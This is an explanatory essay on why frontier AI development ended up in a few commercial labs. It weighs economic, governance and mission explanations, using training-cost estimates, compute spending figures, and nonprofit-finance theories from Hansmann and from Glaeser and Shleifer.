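# Why frontier AI ended up in a few commercial labs: economic, governance and mission explanations

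## What has to be explained, and what are the rival explanations?

A frontier lab trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In December 2026 the three leading labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which does most of this work at Google DeepMind. Universities, governments and independent charities also train models, but none of theirs is among the most capable. Yet the founders of two of the three leading companies set out to serve a public mission. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, wrote a public purpose into its founding documents.

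Scholars, campaigners and the companies disagree about why frontier AI ended up in a few commercial labs. Some argue that only companies could afford to build such systems. Others blame decisions about control and funding that people could have made differently. A third group points to what founders and researchers believed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

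### The leaders and their legal forms

New models take the top place every month or two, but they come from the same few companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, merges many tests of ability into a single score. Eight models in succession set a record on it between August 2025 and early June 2026. OpenAI built six of them, Google DeepMind one and Anthropic one. The three companies differ in legal form:

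- Google belongs to Alphabet, a conventional for-profit corporation.
- OpenAI trains its models in a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls.
- Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and a body of trustees without a financial stake, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally has the authority to elect a majority of its directors.

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to owners, a ban known as the non-distribution constraint. It can take gifts and grants, borrow, and charge for what it does, but it cannot sell an investor a share of its future profits.

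A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk to explain how this differs from an ordinary company. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duties to shareholders, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a PBC could have weighed other things. They also have a good deal of discretion, because the company largely decides how to measure its own public benefit. Anthropic's one-sentence statement of purpose has already changed once. Willison (2026), a software developer who went through the company's incorporation papers, found that the 2021 version referred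 to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", while later versions refer to its "long term benefit".

All three leaders are therefore for-profit companies at the level where the models get built. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described as the largest initial public offering in history, at $81.3 billion. OpenAI is harder to classify because its controlling shareholder is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the company and held 26% of its equity when the present arrangement took effect in October 2025, against roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors. However, no nonprofit trains frontier models itself, without investors who expect a return.

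### How far the field has shifted

Academic labs produced about 65% of large-scale AI models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024). By 2022, teams made up only of industry researchers accounted for 81%. The paper covers 650 notable models. A model counted as notable if it advanced the state of the art, had historical importance, or ranked in the top tenth of AI publications of its period by citations. It counted as large-scale if it was in the top quarter of its contemporaries by compute, meaning the chips, and the time on them, used in training.

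The gap was even wider for the kind of model that later became the frontier. Industrial labs on their own made 16 of the 23 models released in 2022 with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and academic institutions on their own made one. The largest self-supervised model from an academic-led team, ProtT5-XXL, ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and still used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest.

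The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives a more recent count, in which companies alone made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%. Companies and universities made five together, academia made one on its own, and two came from elsewhere. This count does not continue Besiroglu and colleagues' series, because it covers all notable models, not only the compute-heavy ones. It is also not exhaustive, since Epoch AI picks the models by hand, using similar criteria. A model can be notable without being anywhere near the frontier.

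Ownership of AI supercomputers also shifted toward companies. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems. Each system stood on one campus, contained chips suited to AI training, and had at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful AI supercomputer at the time. They classed a system as private if a company owned it, public if a government body or university did, and mixed if ownership was shared between the two. The private share of total performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%.

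The sample covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. But companies disclose less about their machines than governments do, so the true private share could well be higher. Ownership also differs from use, since a university can rent time on a company's machines.

These figures are less independent than they look, because Epoch AI researchers helped write both papers and Stanford takes its list of models from Epoch AI. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) uses separate evidence, 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. In 2012 the winners of ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, surprised the field by training their model on graphics processors and clearly beating older methods. Ahmed and Wahed estimated how many papers each kind of institution would have published at AI conferences without that surprise, using computer science conferences outside AI as the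 comparison. Large technology firms published 44 more papers per conference per year than estimated, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201st to 300th published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301st to 500th published five fewer. Ahmed and Wahed concluded from the papers' vocabulary that access to compute explained part of the divergence.

### Why more compute has tended to give better models

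During a training run, the single long computation that produces a model, a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the software adjusts its parameters to make the error smaller. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic at about six operations per parameter per fragment of text:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × fragments of text

A model ten times as large that trains on ten times as much text needs about a hundred times the compute. Its error on text it has not seen falls fairly predictably. Researchers describe the relation as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes a roughly constant proportion of the error that training can remove. A lab can therefore estimate how much a bigger run will reduce the error before paying for it. To keep improving at the same rate, the lab also has to multiply its compute each time rather than add a fixed amount.

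Compute mattered less before 2012, when, according to Ahmed and Wahed, most researchers used general-purpose processors and competed mainly on ideas. Specialised chips ended that parity. Self-supervised learning then removed the need for people to label data, because the raw text itself supplies the right answers, and compute became one of the main bottlenecks. The compute used for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Pilz and colleagues call this growth a major driver of improvements in capability.

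Clever methods can close part of a gap in compute. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. But a company with far more compute can adopt the same methods, so a nonprofit that relies on them has to keep finding new ones.

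### Few, commercial, and these ones

An account of how frontier AI ended up in a few commercial labs has to explain why the labs are few, why they are commercial, and why they are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rather than others. A cause of one of these facts may not explain the others.

High cost, for example, can limit frontier AI to a few organisations without making them commercial. In 2019 the most powerful AI supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge, which the US Department of Energy owned. Pilz and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, which very few institutions could have afforded. In the conference papers, research became concentrated in fewer hands once compute began to matter, but elite universities gained almost as much as the big technology firms. Some further cause must explain why universities later disappeared from the frontier.

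A field can also be commercial and fairly crowded. The companies with notable models in 2025 included Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek, LG, ByteDance, Meta, Moonshot and Nvidia. The 91.6% figure is good evidence that companies dominate model-building, but it gives little reason to think that only three of them can lead.

Money and computing hardware are an unreliable guide to which labs lead. In March 2025 xAI owned Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer then known, but no xAI model is among the eight record-holders from August onward. One supercomputer is not a company's whole computing capacity, however, and Google publishes little about its own capacity. Between 2014 and 2025, Meta had 86 notable models, Microsoft had 42 and Anthropic had 13.

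### The economic explanation

According to the economic explanation, costs, markets and state interests made commercial concentration close to inevitable, whoever was in charge. If each better model needs a multiple of the previous compute, the cost of staying in front multiplies too. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers roughly doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. Investors will pay such sums in exchange for a share of the profits, which a nonprofit is not allowed to offer. A better model then attracts users, the users attract investment, and the investment pays for the next supercomputer. Researchers join the leading labs for both the salaries and the chips. Governments that want the strongest systems built at home have reason to back whoever can build them fastest.

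*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a law professor's comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, gives this view some support, even though Lévesque is a critic of the companies. Lévesque finds that three different legal structures have converged on for-profit goals because the industry needs so much capital. OpenAI cites the need to raise capital and to attract and keep talent as grounds for its 2025 restructuring. The company has an interest in defending that decision, but the sums involved are large. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. By comparison, the OpenAI Foundation is the largest charity in the United States with about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*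 (2026). That wealth consists of its stake in OpenAI, a frontier company.

If this explanation is right, a well-funded nonprofit that tried to stay in front would keep up for a few years and then either fall behind or bring in investors, almost regardless of how good its board was. More generous donors would only delay that choice. If its costs doubled every year, a gift ten times as large would last only a little over three years longer.

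### The governance explanation

Those who favour the governance explanation can accept nearly all of this about cost. They claim that needing capital does not determine who controls an organisation or what it is for, because organisations negotiate terms with their investors. Investors put money into OpenAI even though, from 2019 to 2025, it was a capped-profit company, in which their returns had a fixed ceiling and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. They still hold shares, although the nonprofit appoints the company's whole board. The campaigners of Not For Private Gain point out that the nonprofit also kept approval rights over safety and security decisions in the 2025 restructuring, including the power to halt a model's release. They add that how OpenAI uses the new structure may matter more than its legal terms.

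For a nonprofit, aiming to build the most capable model in the world was also a choice. It could have stayed slightly behind the frontier and worked on safety research or models for public use, at a much lower cost.

The governance explanation holds that the fate of a well-funded nonprofit depends on what its founders decided before it raised large sums: who could dismiss whom, how many funders it relied on, whether its directors were independent of its managers, and what it would do if it could not afford to lead. A nonprofit with strong safeguards could stay near the frontier under charitable control or deliberately leave the race, while one with weak safeguards would turn commercial even if it had enough money. A purely economic account has trouble explaining that last outcome, because it attributes the commercial turn to a lack of money. Anyone defending the governance explanation has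 to name the decisions that mattered and show that a workable alternative was available at the time.

### The mission explanation

The mission explanation is mainly about the third fact, the identity of the labs. The claim is that founders' and researchers' beliefs about AGI determined which labs exist and which of them lead. Someone who expects AGI within a decade or two, and expects it to change everything, will fund ever larger training runs long before customers ask for the result. They will also want to be at the front, where they think they can influence how things turn out, and may accept investors, products and competition in order to be there. Richer companies without that conviction had other uses for their money. This would explain how two start-ups came to lead a field in which several of the world's largest companies had a head start.

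Mission statements alone cannot establish this. As Lévesque notes, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all claim to benefit humanity, in very similar words. Better evidence would be costly action that the belief explains and the prospect of profit does not, such as a large bet on scale when most of the industry thought it foolish.

If beliefs are decisive, a nonprofit needs more than money to reach the frontier. A well-funded nonprofit without a strong conviction about AGI would spread its money across respectable research and never become a frontier lab. If its staff did have that conviction, the nonprofit would reach the frontier early, but they would give up the nonprofit form more or less willingly once it slowed them down. Some might also leave to start a rival if they came to distrust their leaders' judgement.

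OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a company with outside investors and is still among the leading labs. All three explanations broadly fit this history. We can distinguish between them by looking at when OpenAI ran short of money, what other offers it had, and what the people involved wrote to one another at the time, and by comparing OpenAI with labs that faced the same costs under different rules.

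## What does it cost to stay at the frontier?

The cost depends on what is counted. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that OpenAI used up about $40 million worth of hardware and electricity in training GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, and that the machines cost about $800 million to buy. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). That sum includes research and the chips used to answer customers' requests. A charity with $1 billion could have covered the $40 million for GPT-4's training run 25 times, but the same money would last about nine days at Anthropic's rate of spending.

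### The price of one training run

Labs seldom publish what a model cost, so Cottier and colleagues estimated it from the number of chips, the length of the training run and the price of the hardware. They examined 41 models released from October 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. They also collected 142 prices for 24 kinds of hardware.

A lab still has its chips when a run ends, so charging the whole purchase price to one model would exaggerate its cost. The chips have lost some value in the meantime, though, because newer ones do more work per dollar. The preferred method in the paper charges the run with that loss. This is the run's amortised cost, the share of the purchase price that matches the part of the hardware's useful life the run consumes. The calculation has four steps:

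1. Take the price of a chip and add its share of the server and of the network between servers. The network adds about 23%.
2. Reduce that price for age. Hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year, so a chip that is a year old when the run begins counts at about 72% of what it cost.
3. Charge the run for the time it occupies the chips, using the formula below.
4. Add the electricity, which depends on the chips' power draw, the data centre's overhead and the local price per kilowatt-hour.

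amortised cost ≈ starting value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and a year has 8,760 hours. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chip is losing value when the run starts. The chip loses 28% of its value over a full year, rather than 32%, because the rate applies to its remaining value, which keeps shrinking.

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 new, including its share of the server and network, and is a year old when it starts a 90-day training run. It is worth about $21,700 at the start and loses about $1,700 of that value during the run. Ten thousand such chips would cost $300 million to buy, but the amortised cost of the run would be only about $17 million plus electricity.

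A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by the hourly price of renting the chip in the cloud. Its estimates are about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think they overstate what most labs pay, since developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates. The two methods' estimates are much closer for how fast costs grow than for what any one model cost.

Chips made up 44% of the amortised cost on average, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and electricity 9%. The estimates are least certain for Google, which designs its own chips and does not sell them, so the paper combines an estimate of their manufacturing cost with the price of comparable Nvidia chips. The paper leaves out the cost of data centre buildings and of buying training data.

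### The billion-dollar forecast

The amortised cost of frontier training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. An estimate based on rental prices instead gives 2.5-fold growth a year. Excluding models trained on Google's chips raises the growth rate to about 2.9-fold. That figure may be the better guide for a nonprofit, because it would have to buy or rent chips on the open market.

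Cottier and colleagues extrapolated from GPT-4's training cost of $40 million in March 2023 that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year.

The forecast has a few weeks left to run and looks roughly right, although the evidence is indirect. The largest training run with a public estimate is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which Our World in Data estimates took about 940 septillion calculations. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a common unit, can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Assuming the chips reached 40% of that speed, the run took about 330 million H100-hours. At $1.95 an hour, a central estimate of what Anthropic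 effectively paid in 2024, that comes to about $640 million. If OpenAI used 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast, the cost would be about $1.3 billion.

Amortised costs tend to be about half of rental costs, so GPT-6 Astra probably cost less than $1 billion by the paper's measure. Another training run may have cost more than that. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

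### Experiments, staff and users

Before the final run, researchers train many smaller models to test ideas, and some of their attempts fail. Cottier and colleagues therefore made a third estimate, which covers all the compute and research staff that go into a model. They made it for GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3. They judged from developers' disclosures that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run.

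On this basis, OpenAI used about $4 million worth of hardware to develop GPT-3 and about $90 million worth to develop GPT-4. The number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284. With staff equity included, research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total cost across the four models, hardware for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. The staff figures are rough because they rely on guesses about how much of each contributor's time went into the model.

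A lab cannot save much by skipping experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes software progress as the product of researchers, who think of ideas and write the code to test them, and compute, which runs the tests. In one model the paper uses, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling the staff alone would then make progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling both would make it twice as fast. A nonprofit with excellent researchers and few chips would therefore be at a disadvantage well before the final training run.

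Once a model is trained, it also takes compute to answer users, which the industry calls inference. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai, the three companies for which it could find data. MiniMax and Z.ai both listed their shares in January 2026.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
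| Compute for research and training | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Total expenses, including staff | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

All three companies used more compute to develop models than to run them for customers. The Chinese figures come from listing documents. Anthropic's come from press reports of projections it made near the end of the year, and Epoch AI calls them "somewhat speculative". The figure for research and training combines final runs with experiments, so it does not show what any one model cost. Anthropic probably now uses a larger share of its compute to serve customers, because its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly four times its revenue for all of 2025.

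Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported cloud compute bill at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, without separating training from use. Anthropic's was $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025.

The division matters for a nonprofit because customer revenue can cover inference, while donors would mainly have to fund research and training, which a lab must pay for before it has anything to sell. Anthropic's gross margin in 2025 was reportedly 40%, which means that about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue went to inference compute. A nonprofit could avoid most inference costs by releasing open-weight models, which anyone may download and run at their own expense, but it would also give up most of the revenue.

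### Spending in 2026 and promises to 2045

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. It spent $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and more than that in the next three months. According to You's calculations, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which would be about three times what it spent in 2025.

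These rates are higher than the 2.4-fold growth in the cost of training runs, partly because they include the chips that serve a fast-growing number of customers. Anthropic also paid extra to get compute quickly. Compute under short-term commitments cost it $5.0 billion for the quarter, about half of the total, according to its amended share-sale filing of 2 November 2026, as described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, according to the filing.

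Leading labs now need as much electricity as whole power stations produce. Training Gemini Ultra in 2023 required an estimated 35 megawatts (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*). OpenAI's total capacity grew from 200 megawatts at the end of 2023 to about 1,900 at the end of 2025. A 1,000-megawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, OpenAI's capacity would cost more than $70 billion to build. OpenAI instead rents it from cloud companies, which have to provide most of the money up front.

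In return, the cloud companies want long contracts. Anthropic's filing of 2 November lists about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, substantially all for compute and infrastructure. That is more than the roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz's reading of the first prospectus. A further amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the timetable. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion within twelve months of 30 September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest falling between 2031 and 2045. The total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026).

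The $900 billion overstates what it costs to be at the frontier today, because most of it is not due for years and much of the capacity is meant to earn revenue from customers. But Anthropic cannot easily back out. In September, when it expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, most of that was already in deals it could not cancel, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Some agreements require Anthropic to pay even for capacity it leaves idle. Amodei has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. It will lose customers if it orders too little and may be unable to pay if it orders too much.

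### How long would $1 billion have lasted?

A simple and influential example in the argument about OpenAI's early years starts with a nonprofit that has $1 billion, the sum OpenAI's backers pledged when it started in 2015. The nonprofit needs $150 million in 2018, a figure from the history of OpenAI's 2019 change of legal form, and its needs then grow 2.4-fold a year. The second column of figures starts at $50 million instead.

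| Year | Starting at $150 million | Starting at $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $150 million | $50 million |
| 2019 | $360 million | $120 million |
| 2020 | $864 million | $288 million |
| 2021 | $2,074 million | $691 million |

With the higher start, the nonprofit has spent $510 million by the end of 2019, and the remaining $490 million runs out around the end of July 2020. With the lower start, the money lasts until October 2021, only about 1.2 years longer. Tripling the pledge to $3 billion would have the same effect as cutting the costs to a third. The result also doesn't depend much on the exact growth rate. If costs grow 2.0-fold a year, the low end of the paper's interval, the $1 billion lasts until about the end of November 2020. If they grow 2.9-fold, it lasts until about the end of April 2020.

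However, the example applies a growth rate for single training runs to the budget of a whole organisation. Cottier and colleagues' data don't imply that the costs of rent, salaries and every research project grow as fast as the cost of the largest run. The example's starting figure is also a poor match for OpenAI's actual spending.

OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, the year for which the example requires $864 million. The hardware for GPT-3's entire development cost about $4 million. If hardware was 47% to 64% of the total cost, as it was for the other models in the paper, the total including staff was about $6–9 million. The model that put OpenAI at the front of the field therefore cost about 1% of the example's figure for that year, although OpenAI also had other projects and expenses.

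The example is also too high for later years. If it is extended at the same growth rate, it requires $28.7 billion in 2024 and $68.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI's cloud compute cost roughly a quarter as much, at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. That cost did grow 2.4-fold between the two years, so the example's growth rate is realistic but its starting level is too high.

If compute spending grew 2.4-fold a year to reach $6.8 billion, it was about $36 million in 2018, and $1 billion would have covered it until early 2022. If spending tripled each year, which is You's figure for OpenAI, it started at about $9 million and the money would have lasted until autumn 2022. This estimate is crude because it assumes smooth growth over six years and leaves out salaries, which would have used up the money sooner. But by this estimate the money lasts up to two years longer than in the original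 example, long enough for the nonprofit to finish GPT-3 and begin work on its successor.

### From expensive to impossible

The economic explanation holds only if staying at the frontier cost more than a nonprofit could have paid when the decisions were made. If we take $1 billion as a very large gift, each kind of cost passes that limit at a different date. The dates below for a single model start from GPT-4 and use the growth rates from Cottier and colleagues.

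| What the gift has to cover | Known cost | When it passes $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, bought outright | $800 million for GPT-4 | Mid-2023 |
| One year of Anthropic's compute | $433 million in 2023, $2.5 billion in 2024 | 2024 |
| Development of one leading model, with staff | About $140–190 million for GPT-4 | First half of 2025 |
| The final run of one leading model | $40 million for GPT-4 | About the end of 2026 |

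Through 2022, a single very large gift exceeded any of these costs. By the highest of these estimates, GPT-3 and GPT-4 together cost about $200 million to develop, a fifth of the $1 billion pledge. A nonprofit would have needed more than that, because it would also have paid for failed projects and for everything besides research. It would also have had to persuade a cloud company to assemble hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips for it. Even so, cost alone does not show that a nonprofit with $1 billion in hand would have had to leave the frontier in 2019 or 2020, though OpenAI had only a pledge of that amount.

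The case against relying on gifts is much stronger from 2024 on. The leading labs' annual compute bills run to billions of dollars, and a donor would have to give more each year than in all previous years combined. Even if the OpenAI Foundation could sell its whole stake in OpenAI for its $167 billion value, the money would cover Anthropic's present compute spending for only about four years, or less than two if that spending kept growing fourfold a year.

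A nonprofit can also charge for its services, however, so its donors need to cover only the shortfall. Anthropic's expenses exceeded its revenue by about $5.2 billion in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it was close to covering its operating costs, with a loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. A nonprofit with the same customers and contracts would have needed enormous sums for only a few years. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. But Anthropic can offer investors a share of its future profits, which a nonprofit cannot do.

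An organisation that depends on next year's donations would also struggle to get long contracts, because a cloud company that builds a data centre for one customer wants to know that the customer can pay for many years. The organisation might have to rent at short notice instead, at the higher prices that Anthropic paid for half of its compute in the third quarter of 2026. Two labs with equal budgets could then end up with quite different amounts of compute.

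The growth rate reflects what competing companies chose to spend, partly to keep ahead of one another. Nothing technical required the largest training run of 2023 to cost $40 million. If investors had put less into AI, the frontier would have moved more slowly, and a nonprofit could have kept up longer on the same money. But once richer rivals began to spend, one lab's restraint would not have made the frontier any cheaper to reach.

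Labs somewhat behind the frontier spend far less. Z.ai's expenses totaled $312 million in the first half of 2025, including $183 million for research and training compute. At that rate, $1 billion would fund a lab of its size for about a year and a half, not counting revenue.

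## Why is it hard for a nonprofit to raise that money?

The non-distribution constraint rules out only one source of capital, equity, which means selling shares in future profits. Nonprofits' other sources of capital are limited too, and those limits matter more the faster an organisation has to grow.

### Five sources of capital

Nonprofits attract gifts more easily because donors know that no owner can pocket the money. US tax law also lets donors deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income. However, there may not be enough donors who can give on the scale a frontier lab needs. A Fortune headline beside Garfinkle's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026) put America's "megagifts" in 2025 at $19.2 billion, a third of it from MacKenzie Scott. Anthropic spent about half that total on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Pledges can also fall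 through. OpenAI's founders collected only a fraction of the $1 billion their backers had promised.

Grants come with similar limits. The US National Science Foundation had a budget of about $9 billion in 2024 to support most fields of science. Agencies usually award a fixed sum for a particular project, so a lab can't save a grant as a reserve or use it to guarantee a ten-year contract.

A nonprofit is allowed to borrow and pay interest, but lenders have more reason to trust a hospital than a new AI lab. A hospital can pledge buildings that last for decades and a steady income from patients, while a lab's chips lose value quickly and it has no income at first. If a lab has a one-in-five chance of success and will repay nothing if it fails, a lender would need to get back five times the loan from a successful lab to break even, which means interest of 400%. Shareholders in an ordinary company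 take the first losses, which protects its lenders, but a nonprofit has no shareholders. It could offer very high interest that is due only if it succeeds, but that would effectively be equity, and regulators could treat it as a forbidden distribution of profits.

Nonprofits can also save. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*, note that universities have retained income for centuries, and that nonprofit hospitals in California saved windfalls from government payments. But a surplus builds up slowly. An organisation that owns its equipment and grows by 5% a year needs a yearly surplus equal to 5% of the equipment's value. If it needs 2.4 times as much equipment each year, the surplus must be 140%, or 70% if lenders pay for half of the equipment.

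A nonprofit's managers may not put the whole surplus into growth either. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) argues that weak governance often makes nonprofits resemble workers' cooperatives, and finds signs that elite workers have taken control of hospitals, museums, universities and churches. This might limit growth less at an AI lab, where the elite workers are researchers who want more compute.

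Equity suits a risky project better than debt because investors share in the gains. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026), which gave the new investors about 6.7% of the company. It went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). After dilution by the new shares, the May investors' $65 billion stake was worth roughly $95 billion, a gain that no donor or ordinary lender could have made.

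Anthropic's founders didn't have to give up control to raise money. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company the founders own has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust keeps its power over the board. Investors bought the shares anyway. A nonprofit's main disadvantage is therefore that it can't offer investors profits, and it couldn't make up for that by offering them board seats.

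### Hansmann on trust and capital

If the nonprofit form makes capital hard to raise, it needs some compensating advantage to survive. Henry Hansmann, an American law professor, proposed one in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a more recent article in the Columbia Law Review, calls his account the leading economic theory.

Hansmann called the problem that nonprofits solve "contract failure", which occurs when buyers cannot tell whether they got what they paid for. A person who pays a relief agency to feed strangers abroad will probably never find out how much food arrived. A for-profit agency could deliver less and keep the difference. Managers of a nonprofit have less to gain from cheating because they cannot distribute the savings to themselves. The same reasoning applies to nursing homes and day care, where the person paying often isn't the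 one who receives the service. *Roles of Public, Private, and Nonprofit Enterprise in Human Services* calls the nonprofit form "a crude but effective consumer protection device".

Hansmann recognised that the same ban leaves nonprofits short of capital, because gifts, loans and past surpluses often don't make up for the lack of shareholders. He defended their exemption from corporate income tax as compensation, since it lets them keep more of what they earn. When he wrote in the early 1980s, the top corporate rate was 46%, so a nonprofit could keep about 85% more of each dollar of surplus than a taxed company. At the present rate of 21% it can keep about 27% more, but a lab that is losing money gains nothing from the exemption.

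The theory predicts that nonprofits will do well where buyers need protection and demand grows slowly. When demand grows fast, for-profit firms should take most of the new business, even if customers would prefer a nonprofit. Demand for frontier AI is growing fast, and its customers need less protection than the relief agency's donors. A company that buys access to a model can test it on its own work and switch to a rival if the results are poor. Buyers find it much harder to check whether a lab takes adequate care to prevent disasters, but they have little reason to pay extra for that care because most of the benefit goes to other people.

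*A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that Hansmann's theory of contract failure explains less than it once did. Nonprofit universities persist even though rankings now give students plenty of information about them, while most dental practices are for-profit despite patients knowing little about dentistry. The paper argues that an organisation's purpose itself helps nonprofits succeed. Even if that explains why people choose nonprofits, a purpose doesn't give investors a return.

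### Why a founder might give up profits

Glaeser and Shleifer ask why a completely selfish entrepreneur would choose a legal form that limits how much money they can take out. In their model, nonprofit status commits the entrepreneur to "soft incentives", meaning a weaker reason to exploit people who have already paid, donated or started work.

For example, suppose a founder could save $100 per customer by lowering quality after the customer has paid, but doing so would trouble the founder's conscience as much as losing $60. In a for-profit firm, the founder would gain a net $40 and so would lower quality. In a nonprofit, the founder can enjoy the savings only indirectly, such as through a nicer office or a lighter workload. If those benefits are worth 50 cents on the dollar, the founder gains only $50, which isn't enough to justify lowering quality. Customers can predict this and will pay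 more from the start. The founder does better with a nonprofit if the higher price makes up for the reduced value of the profits.

Founders who care about quality gain more from choosing nonprofit status, because the choice also signals that they care. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that donors would favour nonprofits even without tax advantages, because a gift influences what a nonprofit does more than what a for-profit does.

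The model suggests why people who worried about powerful AI would start a nonprofit. A researcher who accepts a lower salary for the sake of a mission, or a donor who pays for research years before there is a product, needs some assurance that the founders won't later use the results to enrich themselves. But the value of that assurance depends on how much of the lab's money comes from people who want it. If capital needs multiply every year, donors soon provide only a small part of the total, and investors want the opposite assurance, that the lab will distribute its profits. A founder would then be tempted to start as a nonprofit and later become a for-profit. Early donors who expected this would have much less reason to trust the nonprofit.

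### Health insurers and hospitals

American health care offers a partial test of these theories because it has had large nonprofits in markets that grew at different speeds. Health maintenance organisations (HMOs) provide care through a network of doctors for a fixed monthly fee. Around 1980 most HMO members belonged to nonprofit plans, which a federal programme of grants and loans had helped to start. The programme ended in the early 1980s, membership grew rapidly, and by the late 1990s most members were in for-profit plans, as Hansmann's theory predicts.

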